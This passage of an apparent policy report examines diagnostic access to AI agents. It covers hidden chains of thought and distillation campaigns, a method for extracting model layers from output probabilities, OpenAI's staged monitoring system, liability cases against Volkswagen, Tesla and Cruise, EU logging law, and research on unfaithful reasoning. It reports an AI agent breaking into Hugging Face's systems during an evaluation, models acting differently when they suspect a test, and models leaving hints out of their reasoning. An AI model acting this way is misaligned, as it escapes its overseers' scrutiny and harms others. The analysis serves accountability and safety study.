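Developers noticed the loss immediately. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison called the policy "a big step backwards" because he could run a complex prompt and not see key details of how the model handled it. He took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI didn't want rivals to train their models on reasoning it had paid to develop. OpenAI admitted that the decision had disadvantages and said it had taught the model to repeat any useful ideas from its chain of thought in the answer. This helps someone looking for a mistake less than someone who wants a better answer,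 because a mistaken idea would be repeated only if the model classed it as useful.

### Copying a model through its outputs

In March 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that customers could use the text probabilities some makers let them see to work out parts of a language model that the makers hadn't intended to reveal. The last layer of a language model turns an internal list of *h* numbers into a score for each of tens of thousands of possible pieces of text. At most *h* sets of scores can be independent, no matter how many a customer collects, so counting the independent ones reveals *h*. The same rank calculation is used to test whether a system is observable. The researchers also recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20. OpenAI and Google then made the attack harder by changing their APIs, the interfaces that customers' programs use to access the models.

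One layer is only a small part of a model. Distillation is a bigger commercial threat because the copier needs only enough good outputs to train on. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, explains that chains of thought are especially valuable for distillation because they can contain information that the final answer leaves out.

Companies made many such complaints in 2026. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports that in February Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, and that in a memo to the US Congress OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of copying American models. In July someone tried to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports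 that about 16,000 requests came from over 4,000 users during a surge on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI attributed the core of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, but wasn't sure that all the operators were working together.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that the operators manipulated the models into reproducing the protected text, without breaking encryption or getting into a database. OpenAI did not disclose how often this worked.

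The number of accounts helps explain why companies restrict access for everyone. In the July surge, accounts averaged about four requests each, which would look ordinary if a company examined them one at a time. In a separate case that Tom's Hardware also describes, Anthropic said Moonshot had relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in ten days, or fewer than six a day per account. Moonshot had denied in July that it built its Kimi K3 model by distillation. When a company can't reliably distinguish copiers from customers, the simplest way to protect the valuable text is to hide it from all users.

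Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers have also obtained training data by buying logs of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts. Blocking accounts doesn't stop these purchases, but hiding the reasoning helps a little, because customers can't sell text they never received. The article also says that China rejects the accusations, and that OpenAI and Anthropic arguably trained their own models on pirated books and articles copied from the web.

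The defences have become much stronger, at least by the companies' own measurements. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI tested whether automated attackers could recover reasoning that a model had produced for an earlier request and that the company had withheld from ordinary users. The attackers succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2 per cent of the time against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

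Some of the new protection comes from limits in the API. In long conversations, customers' programs send the model's earlier reasoning back in encrypted form so the model can continue from it. The API now discards this reasoning if the customer edits a message that came before it. IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, a Chinese news report, adds that older models with weaker safeguards can no longer read the new models' reasoning. A developer can still run the basic debugging experiment of changing one message to see how the agent's behaviour changes, but only without the original reasoning that followed the message.

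OpenAI also defends secrecy on safety grounds. A distilled copy may acquire the original's skill at finding weaknesses in software without its training to refuse harmful requests. The company tested this by training two copies of the same "student" model on a stronger model's work in programming and defensive security. One received the exact reasoning, and the other received what users normally see, including summaries of the reasoning. According to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the student with the exact reasoning usually did better after the first round of training. After further training, it did better only with the most computation OpenAI tested. With less, the student trained on summaries did better.

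OpenAI concludes that hiding the reasoning may limit the spread of dangerous skills. The result partly supports this, but it also suggests that someone copying the model can learn a lot from the summaries. The exact reasoning did not give a clear advantage throughout, which makes the result a weaker argument for hiding the text from everyone.

O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that customers pay for the chain of thought and need it. He accepts that it isn't always reliable, but says it often gives the first sign that an agent has gone wrong, so hiding it lets a bad run continue for longer. His argument applies mainly to deployers, because OpenAI can still read the hidden text and run monitors on it. When the text is hidden to protect trade secrets, a deployer whose agent is deleting files has to rely on the maker to notice.

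### Users in the records

Privacy advocates have a broader objection, because the maker may be the one they don't want reading the diagnostic data. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of 30 experts who met in Valencia for three days in March 2026. It describes a paradox of traceability, in which the logs that make an agent accountable can also be a form of surveillance. A medical agent that could make a catastrophic mistake needs an audit trail, but that trail may contain intimate details about patients. An agent that monitors the devices in someone's home needs a monitor of its own, which will hold a record of the household.

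These are expert judgements about likely problems, and the workshop didn't measure how often such records leak. The concern is still reasonable because an agent's log usually covers more than a conversation. Someone who asks an agent to arrange a meeting may give it access to their calendar and inbox, including messages from people who have never used the agent or agreed to its terms.

Even a maker that means to protect users' privacy can be forced to keep records and hand them over. In May 2025, in copyright litigation brought by *The New York Times* and other plaintiffs, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those from conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI normally removed deleted conversations within 30 days, and it objected that the order conflicted with its privacy commitments. The general duty to keep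 new logs ended in September 2025, but OpenAI still had to hold the logs it had already saved under the order. The court later ordered it to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million logs with identifying details removed.

The court had a sensible reason for its order, since evidence of what ChatGPT had reproduced might otherwise have disappeared, but most of the users had nothing to do with the dispute. A maker can keep a promise to delete data only if the law lets it, so the most cautious privacy advocates would prefer that it not record sensitive details at all. That would deprive the maker, as well as everyone else, of diagnostic access, whereas a maker that hides the chain of thought from customers can still read it.

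### The cost of monitoring

The argument from cost became more concrete in August 2026, when OpenAI published an estimate of how much computation monitoring uses. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation, and OpenAI then expanded the monitoring of its own research. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) puts the overhead at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", though it varies a lot with the kind of work. Inference compute is the computation used to run a model rather than to train it.

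In the new system, probes read the model's activations at every token, the short piece of text that a model produces at each step. Suspicious activity goes to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

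Stages save money because the expensive investigators see only a small part of the work. Let *a* be the cost of the first check, *e* the share of work that it passes on, and *b* the cost of a full investigation, with *a* and *b* measured relative to the cost of the work itself. The overhead is

$$a + eb$$

Suppose the first check costs 2 per cent as much as the work it examines, and a full investigation costs three times as much as that work. If the first check sends 6 per cent of the work for full investigation, the overhead is 0.02 + 0.06 × 3 = 0.20, or 20 per cent. Investigating everything would cost 300 per cent. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a maker would want to send as little work as possible for full investigation, even though sending less increases the chance of missing something.

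The 20 per cent figure applies only to the work that OpenAI requires to be monitored, not to all its computing. The requirement covers training by trial and error and evaluations in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, use tools. It also covers all other use of Astra with tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company did not disclose what share of its total computing this work represents. If the work were a quarter of all inference, monitoring would add 5 per cent to the total. A spokesperson said that the cost came from internal research and that OpenAI would not pass it on to customers.

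Some forms of diagnostic access are less expensive. Nian and colleagues found that checking and logging an agent's tool calls added less than 1% to the response time. The large cost comes from using models to examine what other models do. A maker could save money by logging every action and using models to monitor only a sample, but the monitoring would then cover less activity. OpenAI previously concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover all training runs and other uses of its models with tools.

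Even expensive monitoring may be too slow. An alert after 30 minutes would have come far too late in the junction case, but it would be more useful against an intrusion that lasted several days, like the one at Hugging Face.

### Compromises and what each gives up

Most people who argue for restricting access would keep diagnostic channels but limit who can use them, how much they reveal or how long the records last. They want to reduce *qH* in the inequality while keeping most of the ability to diagnose faults.

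Hardware makers can lock the debug port. In a common design, the chip sends a random number to the engineer's equipment, which signs it with a secret key. The chip checks the signature using a public key stored in it at the factory, and opens the port only if the signature is valid. Because the number changes each time, an eavesdropper can't reuse an old reply. An attacker who finds the port still needs the key, so this is much safer than just hiding the port. But anyone who steals the key, or bribes someone who has it, may be able to open every device that accepts it. Independent repairers and security researchers also lose access unless the maker helps them.

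A summary of the chain of thought shows a user roughly what the agent is doing but hides the exact text. This makes debugging harder because the summary can omit the cause of a fault. Suppose the agent that emptied the mirror folder had written that every folder inside it was disposable. A summary saying that the agent "cleaned up the test environment" would be accurate but leave out that mistaken assumption. The developer couldn't tell whether the agent had never considered the linked folders or the summary had omitted them. Summaries also don't fully prevent copying, as OpenAI's student models showed.

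Under tiered access, a maker gives approved users more access than others. OpenAI already does this with its models' capabilities. Before it released Astra, OpenAI said that advanced cybersecurity work would initially be available to a group of testers and then to more defenders. According to OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6.2, quoted by the blogger thezvi, OpenAI limits the version that refuses the fewest security requests to a smaller, separately approved group and keeps monitoring them. A maker could do the same with chains of thought or activations, for example by showing a hospital its own agent's full reasoning and an anonymous account only a summary.

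Tiered access would address much of O'Shei's complaint, because someone using thousands of fake accounts to copy an agent would struggle to get them all approved. But the maker would decide who qualifies, and it has little reason to approve a critic, competitor or outside evaluator who might find an embarrassing fault. Approved users may also have to give up some privacy, since the maker will want to know who they are and monitor how they use the access.

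Short retention protects users because nobody can steal or demand a log that no longer exists, but it can also seriously hinder an investigation, as the Greek case shows. Vodafone's switches kept their transaction logs for only five days to leave space for billing data, and the intruders had been active for months before anyone noticed. During the inquiry, an upgrade erased access logs, and the company destroyed visitor books when their six-month retention period ended. Prevelakis and Spinellis say that lost or missing records are one reason investigators can only speculate about how the intruders got in.

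Jenkins and colleagues suggest retention rules that separate routine data from evidence a regulator might need. For example, a maker could delete ordinary logs after 30 days and keep those that a monitor had flagged. This works for faults the monitor recognises. The software in Athens ran for months before it caused a visible error, and such a rule would have deleted the early records as routine.

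They also recommend selective disclosure, which lets the holder of a log reveal one part and keep the rest private. One method uses a hash, a short code computed from a piece of data that changes if the data changes. For each field in the log, the maker adds a random number, computes the hash and gives it to the auditor. In a dispute, the maker reveals only the relevant field and its random number, and the auditor recomputes the hash to confirm that nobody has altered the field since. The other random numbers, which stay secret, prevent the auditor from working out the remaining fields by trying likely values.

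This method could suit an auditor with a precise question. For example, an auditor would need the real location of each deleted file, but not its contents, to find out whether the agent in the junction case deleted anything outside the mirror. The method is less useful to someone who is looking for the cause of a fault and doesn't yet know which fields to ask for.

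## The case for compelling makers to keep records

Tiered access, short retention and selective disclosure leave the maker to decide what its agent records. Accident investigators, regulators and people who sue after an injury object to the maker deciding this alone, because the records may show that it was to blame. Their argument applies even to honest makers, because a company that weighs its own costs and benefits correctly can still leave out a recorder that would be worth having for society as a whole.

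### Why a maker might leave out the recorder

The figures in this example are illustrative. A recorder costs $1m and helps the maker find faults whose repair is worth $5m. There is also a 10 per cent chance that its records will prove a claim that would otherwise fail, adding $60m in damages, or $6m on average. In millions of dollars, the maker's expected gain from the recorder is

$$5 - 1 - 0.10 \times 60 = -2$$

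so the maker does better without it. But damages only move money from the maker to the victim. If we count both of them, the $6m cancels out and the recorder is worth 5 − 1 = $4m. By leaving it out, the maker saves itself $2m and costs the victim $6m.

The same problem affects the earlier rule that access is worthwhile when *k* + *qH* < *pL*. A maker has reason to include damages in *qH*, along with stolen secrets and leaked messages. But paying damages to someone the agent has injured does not leave people worse off overall, while password theft usually does.

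Now suppose that courts presume the maker is at fault whenever the records are missing. The victim wins in that 10 per cent of cases with or without the recorder. The maker expects to lose $2m with the recorder and $6m without it, so it builds the recorder. The $4m difference equals what the recorder is worth to everyone, because the maker can no longer avoid the damages by not recording.

The presumption doesn't have to succeed every time. If victims without records win a share *s* of those cases, leaving out the recorder costs the maker 6*s* on average. The maker prefers to record when 6*s* > 2, that is, when victims win more than a third of them.

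The example leaves out two real losses, lawyers' fees and users' privacy. It also assumes that records hurt the maker on balance, but a maker that is rarely at fault may want them for its defence. A presumption against makers whose records are missing will sometimes make a blameless maker pay because a disk failed.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen is the clearest case of deliberate concealment. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that the company's software detected when a diesel car was undergoing an emissions test and turned the full emissions controls on only then. In normal driving, the cars gave off up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Volkswagen*, the scheme covered about 590,000 vehicles sold in the United States. (A language model that suspects it is being tested may also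 behave differently, though nobody need have programmed it to.)

In its plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, Volkswagen admitted that employees had agreed to deceive regulators and customers from about May 2006 to November 2015. Supervisors had realised that they couldn't design a diesel engine that would both meet stricter emissions limits and attract enough buyers. They already knew why the cars polluted, so they wouldn't have learned anything from better diagnostic tools.

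The law already required extensive disclosure. To sell a model, Volkswagen had to submit test results and describe and justify every device that changed how the emissions controls worked. It also had to show that the car's on-board diagnostic system could monitor every part that affected emissions. These duties didn't prevent the fraud, because the company that wrote the cheating software also wrote the applications. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy in 2014 by measuring the exhaust of cars on the road, a method that didn't depend on what Volkswagen reported.

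Volkswagen's internal documents mattered more than the cars' diagnostics because they could show who knew. The U.S. Department of Justice announced that the company had been convicted of three felonies, including obstruction of justice for destroying documents. The keywords in eDiscovery Law's *United States v. Volkswagen AG (E.D. Mich., 2017)* include an instruction to destroy documents and another to keep them on removable media and off the company network.

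The case supports the claim that a maker can't be left to decide what outsiders learn. It also counts against relying on a record that the maker's own software produces, because a law can require a diagnostic system without ensuring that it reports the relevant fact.

### The crash data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

The evidence against Tesla is more mixed. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

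The car's computer packed its camera and sensor data from the crash into a file, which Tesla calls a snapshot, and sent it to the company. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that Tesla's servers confirmed receiving the snapshot and that the car then marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice. After that, the company held the only copy that anyone could easily read.

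Benavides's family and Angulo sued, and from May 2023 onwards they asked for the data. The *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) gives Tesla's explanation for why it couldn't produce the snapshot. Tesla normally finds a snapshot by searching for either the ID number of the car's Autopilot computer or the trip number. It said it had searched for both, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent the file.

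In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. A hacker known as greentheonly, who had spent years taking such computers apart, examined a copy of their contents that October. Within minutes he found the data marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. Tesla then admitted that the file had been on its servers all along.

The plaintiffs argued that this was a cover-up. An engineer on the Autopilot team had testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the company's copy. Both statements could be true if a deletion removed the index entries but left the files in place, though the order doesn't settle this. Tesla also withdrew an employee's testimony that he never powered on the Autopilot computer when the police brought it to a service centre in 2019, after it found evidence that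 didn't fit his account. This mattered because powering on the computer starts automatic processes, including software updates, that could overwrite the snapshot.

In April 2025 Judge Beth Bloom found that Tesla had negligently failed to locate the data, and ordered the company to pay the plaintiffs' related costs. She was not persuaded that Tesla had deliberately withheld the data or tried to destroy it. On her finding, the failure was poor record-keeping with serious consequences. The plaintiffs' lawyers still say it was intentional, while Tesla's lawyer calls the company "clumsy".

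The two sides also disagreed about what the snapshot showed. A video made from it shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At a steady 62 miles an hour, the car would cover those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the system had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. Tesla's lawyer told the jury the data helped the company because it showed an attentive driver could have reacted.

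In its request to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) added that the detection came from a "shadow mode", which gathered data for future features and could not brake or steer. It also said that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. If Tesla is right, the snapshot shows what the car's sensors and software detected, but can't show whether a reasonable maker would have designed the car to act on that detection.

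In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports awards of $19.5m to Benavides's estate and $23.1m to Angulo, plus $200m in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

The missing data may have increased the total. Tesla says the judge ruled that its handling of the data was irrelevant to punitive damages, but only after the jury had heard about it at length. She then let the plaintiffs argue that it showed "consciousness of guilt". Thadani and Siddiqui's anonymous source, who knew the company's thinking, also believed the dispute had probably affected the verdict. Nobody can tell how much of the $200m, if any, resulted from the dispute.

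Bloom refused to set the verdict aside in a decision made public in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* supports reversal on behalf of several business groups. In *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, Curley (2026) reported in November that the company was still asking the appeals court to throw out the verdict, arguing that the driver's recklessness caused the crash.

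The plaintiffs got their evidence because a second copy survived in a computer that the police had kept. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of self-driving cars, advises claimants to make sure nobody touches the car's computer, because a small memory card inside it can hold data going back to the day of purchase. But Greentheonly says Tesla has tightened access to crash data so much that he couldn't recover it from a similar accident today. Tighter access protects drivers from snooping, but it also removes the independent copy that proved Tesla wrong about its own records. An agent that runs entirely on its maker's servers leaves no such copy with anyone else.

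### How American courts treat missing records

American courts can already presume that missing records would have hurt the party that lost them, but they rarely do. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* asked Judge Bloom either to enter judgment against Tesla or to treat the car's defect as proven. She could enter judgment only if she found that Tesla had acted wilfully or in bad faith, that the plaintiffs' case had suffered, and that no milder penalty would be enough. She found neither bad faith nor serious harm to their case, since they already had all the data they had asked for and the trial was still three months away.

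Courts do impose the harsher penalty. In 2018 WeRide, a self-driving car company, sued a rival, AllRide, for allegedly using its technology. Orrick's *Spoliation by Self-Driving Startup Leads to Terminating Sanctions* (2020) describes how AllRide failed to turn off an automatic deletion setting on its e-mail server, which destroyed e-mails from before mid-March 2019 across the company. After an investigation, the judge struck out the defendants' answers and entered a default against them, so they lost without a trial on liability.

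Tesla fared worse in another case, in which a Florida state judge found that the company had acted "willfully or with contumacious and deliberate disregard" of two 2023 orders to hand over test records, according to the order reproduced in CleanTechnica (2025). Tesla produced 123,000 pages on 25 July 2025, four days before the hearing on the matter. This case and *Benavides* together show why investigators want to examine each loss separately, since the same company can lose track of one record by mistake and withhold another on purpose.

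The American rules have a bigger gap, because they protect only records that someone has already made. *Order Granting-in-Part Motion for Sanctions for Spoliation* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2016) explains that the rules on preserving data "do not demand perfection" and apply when a party should have kept the data in anticipation of a lawsuit. A maker will usually have broken no such duty if it deletes its logs every 30 days, long before anyone complains, or if it never built a recorder. In the example above, *s* would then be close to zero unless victims could prove their case in some other way.

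### Cruise's account of its October 2023 crash

Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned mostly by General Motors, had the records and gave an incomplete account of them. On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

The taxi's video and data recorded the dragging, and many Cruise employees knew about it by the next day, when the company met officials. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff played the video in meetings but didn't mention the dragging. They expected officials to see it for themselves, although a poor internet connection sometimes interrupted the video. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it saw the video only up to the taxi's initial stop, while Cruise said it had shown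 the whole video. The department suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October.

Cruise's early written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, also left out the dragging. In September 2024 the company agreed to pay the agency $1.5m. That November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a further $500,000 under a deal that postponed any prosecution.

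It is harder to say how deliberate this was. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and didn't find that senior managers had set out to deceive them. But Cruise was paying the firm, and the later admission about the false report is more serious. The taxi's data can't resolve the separate dispute over how much of the video officials saw, because they were shown it in a meeting.

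Cruise already had a full record, so a duty to record would have changed nothing here. The duty to report the crash and the regulators' power to demand the rest of the video were what mattered. The fines came to about $2m, but losing its permits stopped Cruise's driverless business in the state.

### What the law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. These systems include AI used in listed areas such as hiring, education, policing and critical infrastructure, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. The logs must help people identify risks, track the system's performance after release and monitor its operation.

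The Act lets the maker decide most of what the records contain. Article 12 lists minimum fields only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features: when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who checked the result. It doesn't explicitly require a chain of thought, activations or the full inputs and outputs of every tool call.

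Article 19 requires the provider, roughly what this report calls the maker, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Article 26 requires the deployer to do the same with the logs it controls. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. Six months of logs would not have covered the whole of the Athens phone tapping.

These duties are not yet in force. An amending law moved their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even once they apply, a general coding agent like the one in the junction case would probably fall outside the high-risk categories, so the law wouldn't require anyone to keep the log that could show how it deleted the files.

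A separate EU law, the revised Product Liability Directive, comes closer to the presumption in the example. It covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can order a maker to disclose relevant evidence, and if the maker fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the maker can try to rebut this. The order covers only evidence that the maker has, so a maker that never recorded anything could still avoid this presumption. But the court must also presume a defect when a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm suffered, and the directive's preamble gives the absence of legally required logging as an example. The directive therefore works best alongside the first law, which doesn't apply to most agents.

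Rules for cars are more specific. UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021 in countries that apply it, covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car on motorways and similar roads. Each car must have a data storage system that records when the automation switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre, suffers a severe failure or detects a collision. Each entry includes the date and time and, where relevant, a reason code. The regulation also requires the data to be protected against tampering.

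These entries can show whether the person or the system was driving, which is often the first thing a court wants to know. They don't have to include camera images or what the system detected, so they wouldn't explain why the system failed to brake. The regulation also wouldn't have covered McGee's car, because Autopilot requires constant supervision by the driver and the United States doesn't apply the regulation.

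Event data recorders are older and simpler. They save a few seconds of readings around a crash, including speed, braking, accelerator use, seat belt use and when the airbags fired. The EU has required them in all new cars since July 2024. The US doesn't require them, but its rules specify what they must store in cars that have them. American recorders usually cover the five seconds before a crash, and in December 2024 NHTSA adopted a rule to extend this to 20 seconds.

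Such recorders leave out most of what an automated driving system does, including its view of the road and its planned path. They may also miss collisions with pedestrians. A sudden change in the car's speed or an airbag deployment typically triggers permanent recording, and hitting a person may cause neither. European recorders must not store information that identifies the car or its owner, which protects privacy but makes the data less useful on its own to someone bringing a claim.

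### What investigators of agents want

None of these rules was written for language models that read web pages and run commands. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose that developers and deployers keep three kinds of information for investigators: activity logs, system documentation and access, and details of the tools the agent used. They count the chain of thought as useful evidence. Public databases of AI incidents rarely contain such material because contributions are voluntary and the details can be sensitive.

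They choose these records to test different explanations of an incident, which can begin with how the maker built the agent, something the agent encountered while working, or a mistake in how it understood or carried out the task. In the junction case, the log might show whether the agent had seen that the folders were links. The system's documentation might show whether the agent was instructed to check, and details of the deletion command would show how it treats a junction. An investigator with only one of these records could easily blame the wrong cause.

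Their framework is a proposal, and they haven't shown that investigators reach better conclusions with it. But they point out that a 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI called for analyzing the root causes of incidents, and that the EU had not explained how to do this or what evidence to use.

### Agents used only inside a company

Some of the most capable agents run inside the companies that make them. The AI Act can cover a system that a company builds for its own high-risk use in the EU. For example, a company that made an agent to screen its own job applicants would have to log the agent's activity. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a product's release, and writing a company's research code is not on its list of high-risk uses. The rules on vehicle recorders don't cover these agents either.

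The Hugging Face intrusion exposed this gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* explains that Article 55 of the AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The article interprets this duty as beginning when a model goes on the market. OpenAI says the main model behind the intrusion was an internal research model that was never released to the market.

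In the United States, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident, weeks after 15 states had told the company to preserve its documents. Such demands can cover internal agents, but they come after the event and can't recover information that nobody recorded. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large AI developers to send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, but these summaries are no substitute for logs of what an agent did.

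Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants the law to make companies publish agents' traces, including what engineers asked for and what the agents did. This would cover agents that companies use internally, but publication would bring back the problems of distillation, security and privacy. Giving the traces to an investigator bound by a duty of confidence instead would provide most of the benefit.

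### Objections to mandatory records

Engineers may investigate less openly if anything they write can appear in court. An engineer who writes "we should have caught this" helps colleagues fix the fault but also makes it easier for the next claimant to win. If companies respond by discussing faults only in person, their records may get worse.

Aviation deals with this by treating facts and opinions differently. American law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of an accident out of lawsuits for damages but allows its factual findings. According to Tesla's request to overturn the verdict, Judge Bloom excluded such conclusions in *Benavides* too. A law on agents could likewise protect engineers' later analysis of the action log while requiring makers to keep the log itself. The protection would need an exception for fraud, because Volkswagen's internal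 documents were evidence of what its employees knew.

Tesla also warns that large damages awards will discourage makers from developing safety features, and complains that the plaintiffs used data from a mode meant only to help develop future safety features. On this view, a maker that gathered less data would have been safer in court, which is the incentive in the illustrative example. Requiring every maker to keep a minimum record would reduce that advantage. But makers would still have a reason not to collect data beyond the minimum, and might stop collecting anything the law didn't require.

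Smaller firms worry about fixed costs. If a recording system costs $1m whatever the size of the firm, a company with a million customers pays $1 per customer, while one with ten thousand pays $100. This objection is weaker for action logs, since Nian and colleagues found that checking and logging each tool call added very little delay. The costs of storage, security and legal work are harder for a small firm to cover. Lawmakers could limit the duty to agents that can cause serious harm, but small firms can build such agents too.

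A maker can comply with a logging law and still keep useless records. A log that recorded only "tool call completed" might pass a careless inspection under Article 12, but the auditor of the deleted files would have nothing to check. Producing too much data can also hide the important part. The *Benavides* plaintiffs accused Tesla of handing over some data in an unsearchable format, though Bloom didn't find that it had done so to obstruct them.

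Regulators can answer this by listing the fields they want, as UN Regulation 157 does, but makers then have little reason to record anything else, and a list written for today's agents may soon omit important information. A presumption of fault is more flexible because the maker must work out which records it would need to show that it was not at fault. It also gives the maker a reason to keep good records. However, it works only where a victim knows about the harm and can bring a claim, which is least likely when the agent is used only inside the company that built it.

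## Does an agent's written reasoning remain a reliable diagnostic?

A law requiring every maker to keep its agents' chains of thought would help investigators only if the text reflected why the agents acted. Otherwise the text could lead an engineer to look for the wrong fault, or give a court a plausible motive that had nothing to do with the decision. Researchers have used several methods to test whether the text reflects an agent's actual reasons, and the results have become less encouraging with the newest models.

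### Why the text carries information

In the usual design, a language model produces each token by passing numbers through a fixed stack of layers, however hard the problem is. If a task needs more successive steps than one pass allows, the model has to write an intermediate result as text and read it back on the next pass, much as a person doing long multiplication uses paper. Suppose a model has 100 layers and each layer can do one step. A task of 1,000 steps, each depending on the one before, takes at least ten passes, so the model must write at least nine intermediate results as text.

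This argument doesn't cover easy tasks. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes a model's need to write out its reasoning from its tendency to do so. An agent that must write out its reasoning to finish a task can't easily omit its plan, but one that merely tends to write may stop after a change in training. Deciding to empty a folder takes little reasoning, so an agent may not need to write it out. If the agent in the junction case never mentioned junctions, the developer couldn't conclude that the network didn't represent them as links.

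Investigators have found agents' written reasoning valuable. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, helped to investigate the Hugging Face intrusion. Its chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the inquiry would have been much harder without the agents' chains of thought, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026). The intrusion was long and complicated, and the working-memory argument is strongest for tasks of that kind.

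### Hints that models don't mention

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer. Nobody can read that process directly, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then repeat the question with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably changed its answer, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

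Anthropic ran experiments of this kind in 2025. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its chain of thought mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time. For R1, a model from DeepSeek, the figure was 39 per cent. Both models are now old, but the experiments showed that a chain of thought can look complete and still leave out what decided the answer, which is the information someone debugging an agent needs.

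Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, accept that models omit hints from their written reasoning but argue that an omission may make the text incomplete without making it false. A network's computation spreads across many numbers at once, so any account of it in sentences has to leave things out.

The researchers first reproduced the usual result on three small open models. When a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought didn't mention the hint in at least 80 per cent of cases. They then put these failed chains of thought through two other tests. The first replaces the whole chain with three dots, and if the answer changes, the model must have been using the text. In many settings more than 20 per cent of the failed chains passed this test, and in one setting 60 per cent did. The second trains the model to forget a single step of its reasoning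 and checks whether the answer changes. For one of the three models, at least half of the failed chains that the researchers could test this way passed.

These tests are less demanding than the hint experiments. They show that the model used its written reasoning, but a model can do that and still leave out the hint.

Another of their experiments gives the model more attempts. For each question they generated 128 chains of thought, kept the *n* that ended in the hinted answer, and counted the *c* of those that mentioned the hint. If someone draws *k* of the *n* texts at random, the chance that at least one mentions the hint is

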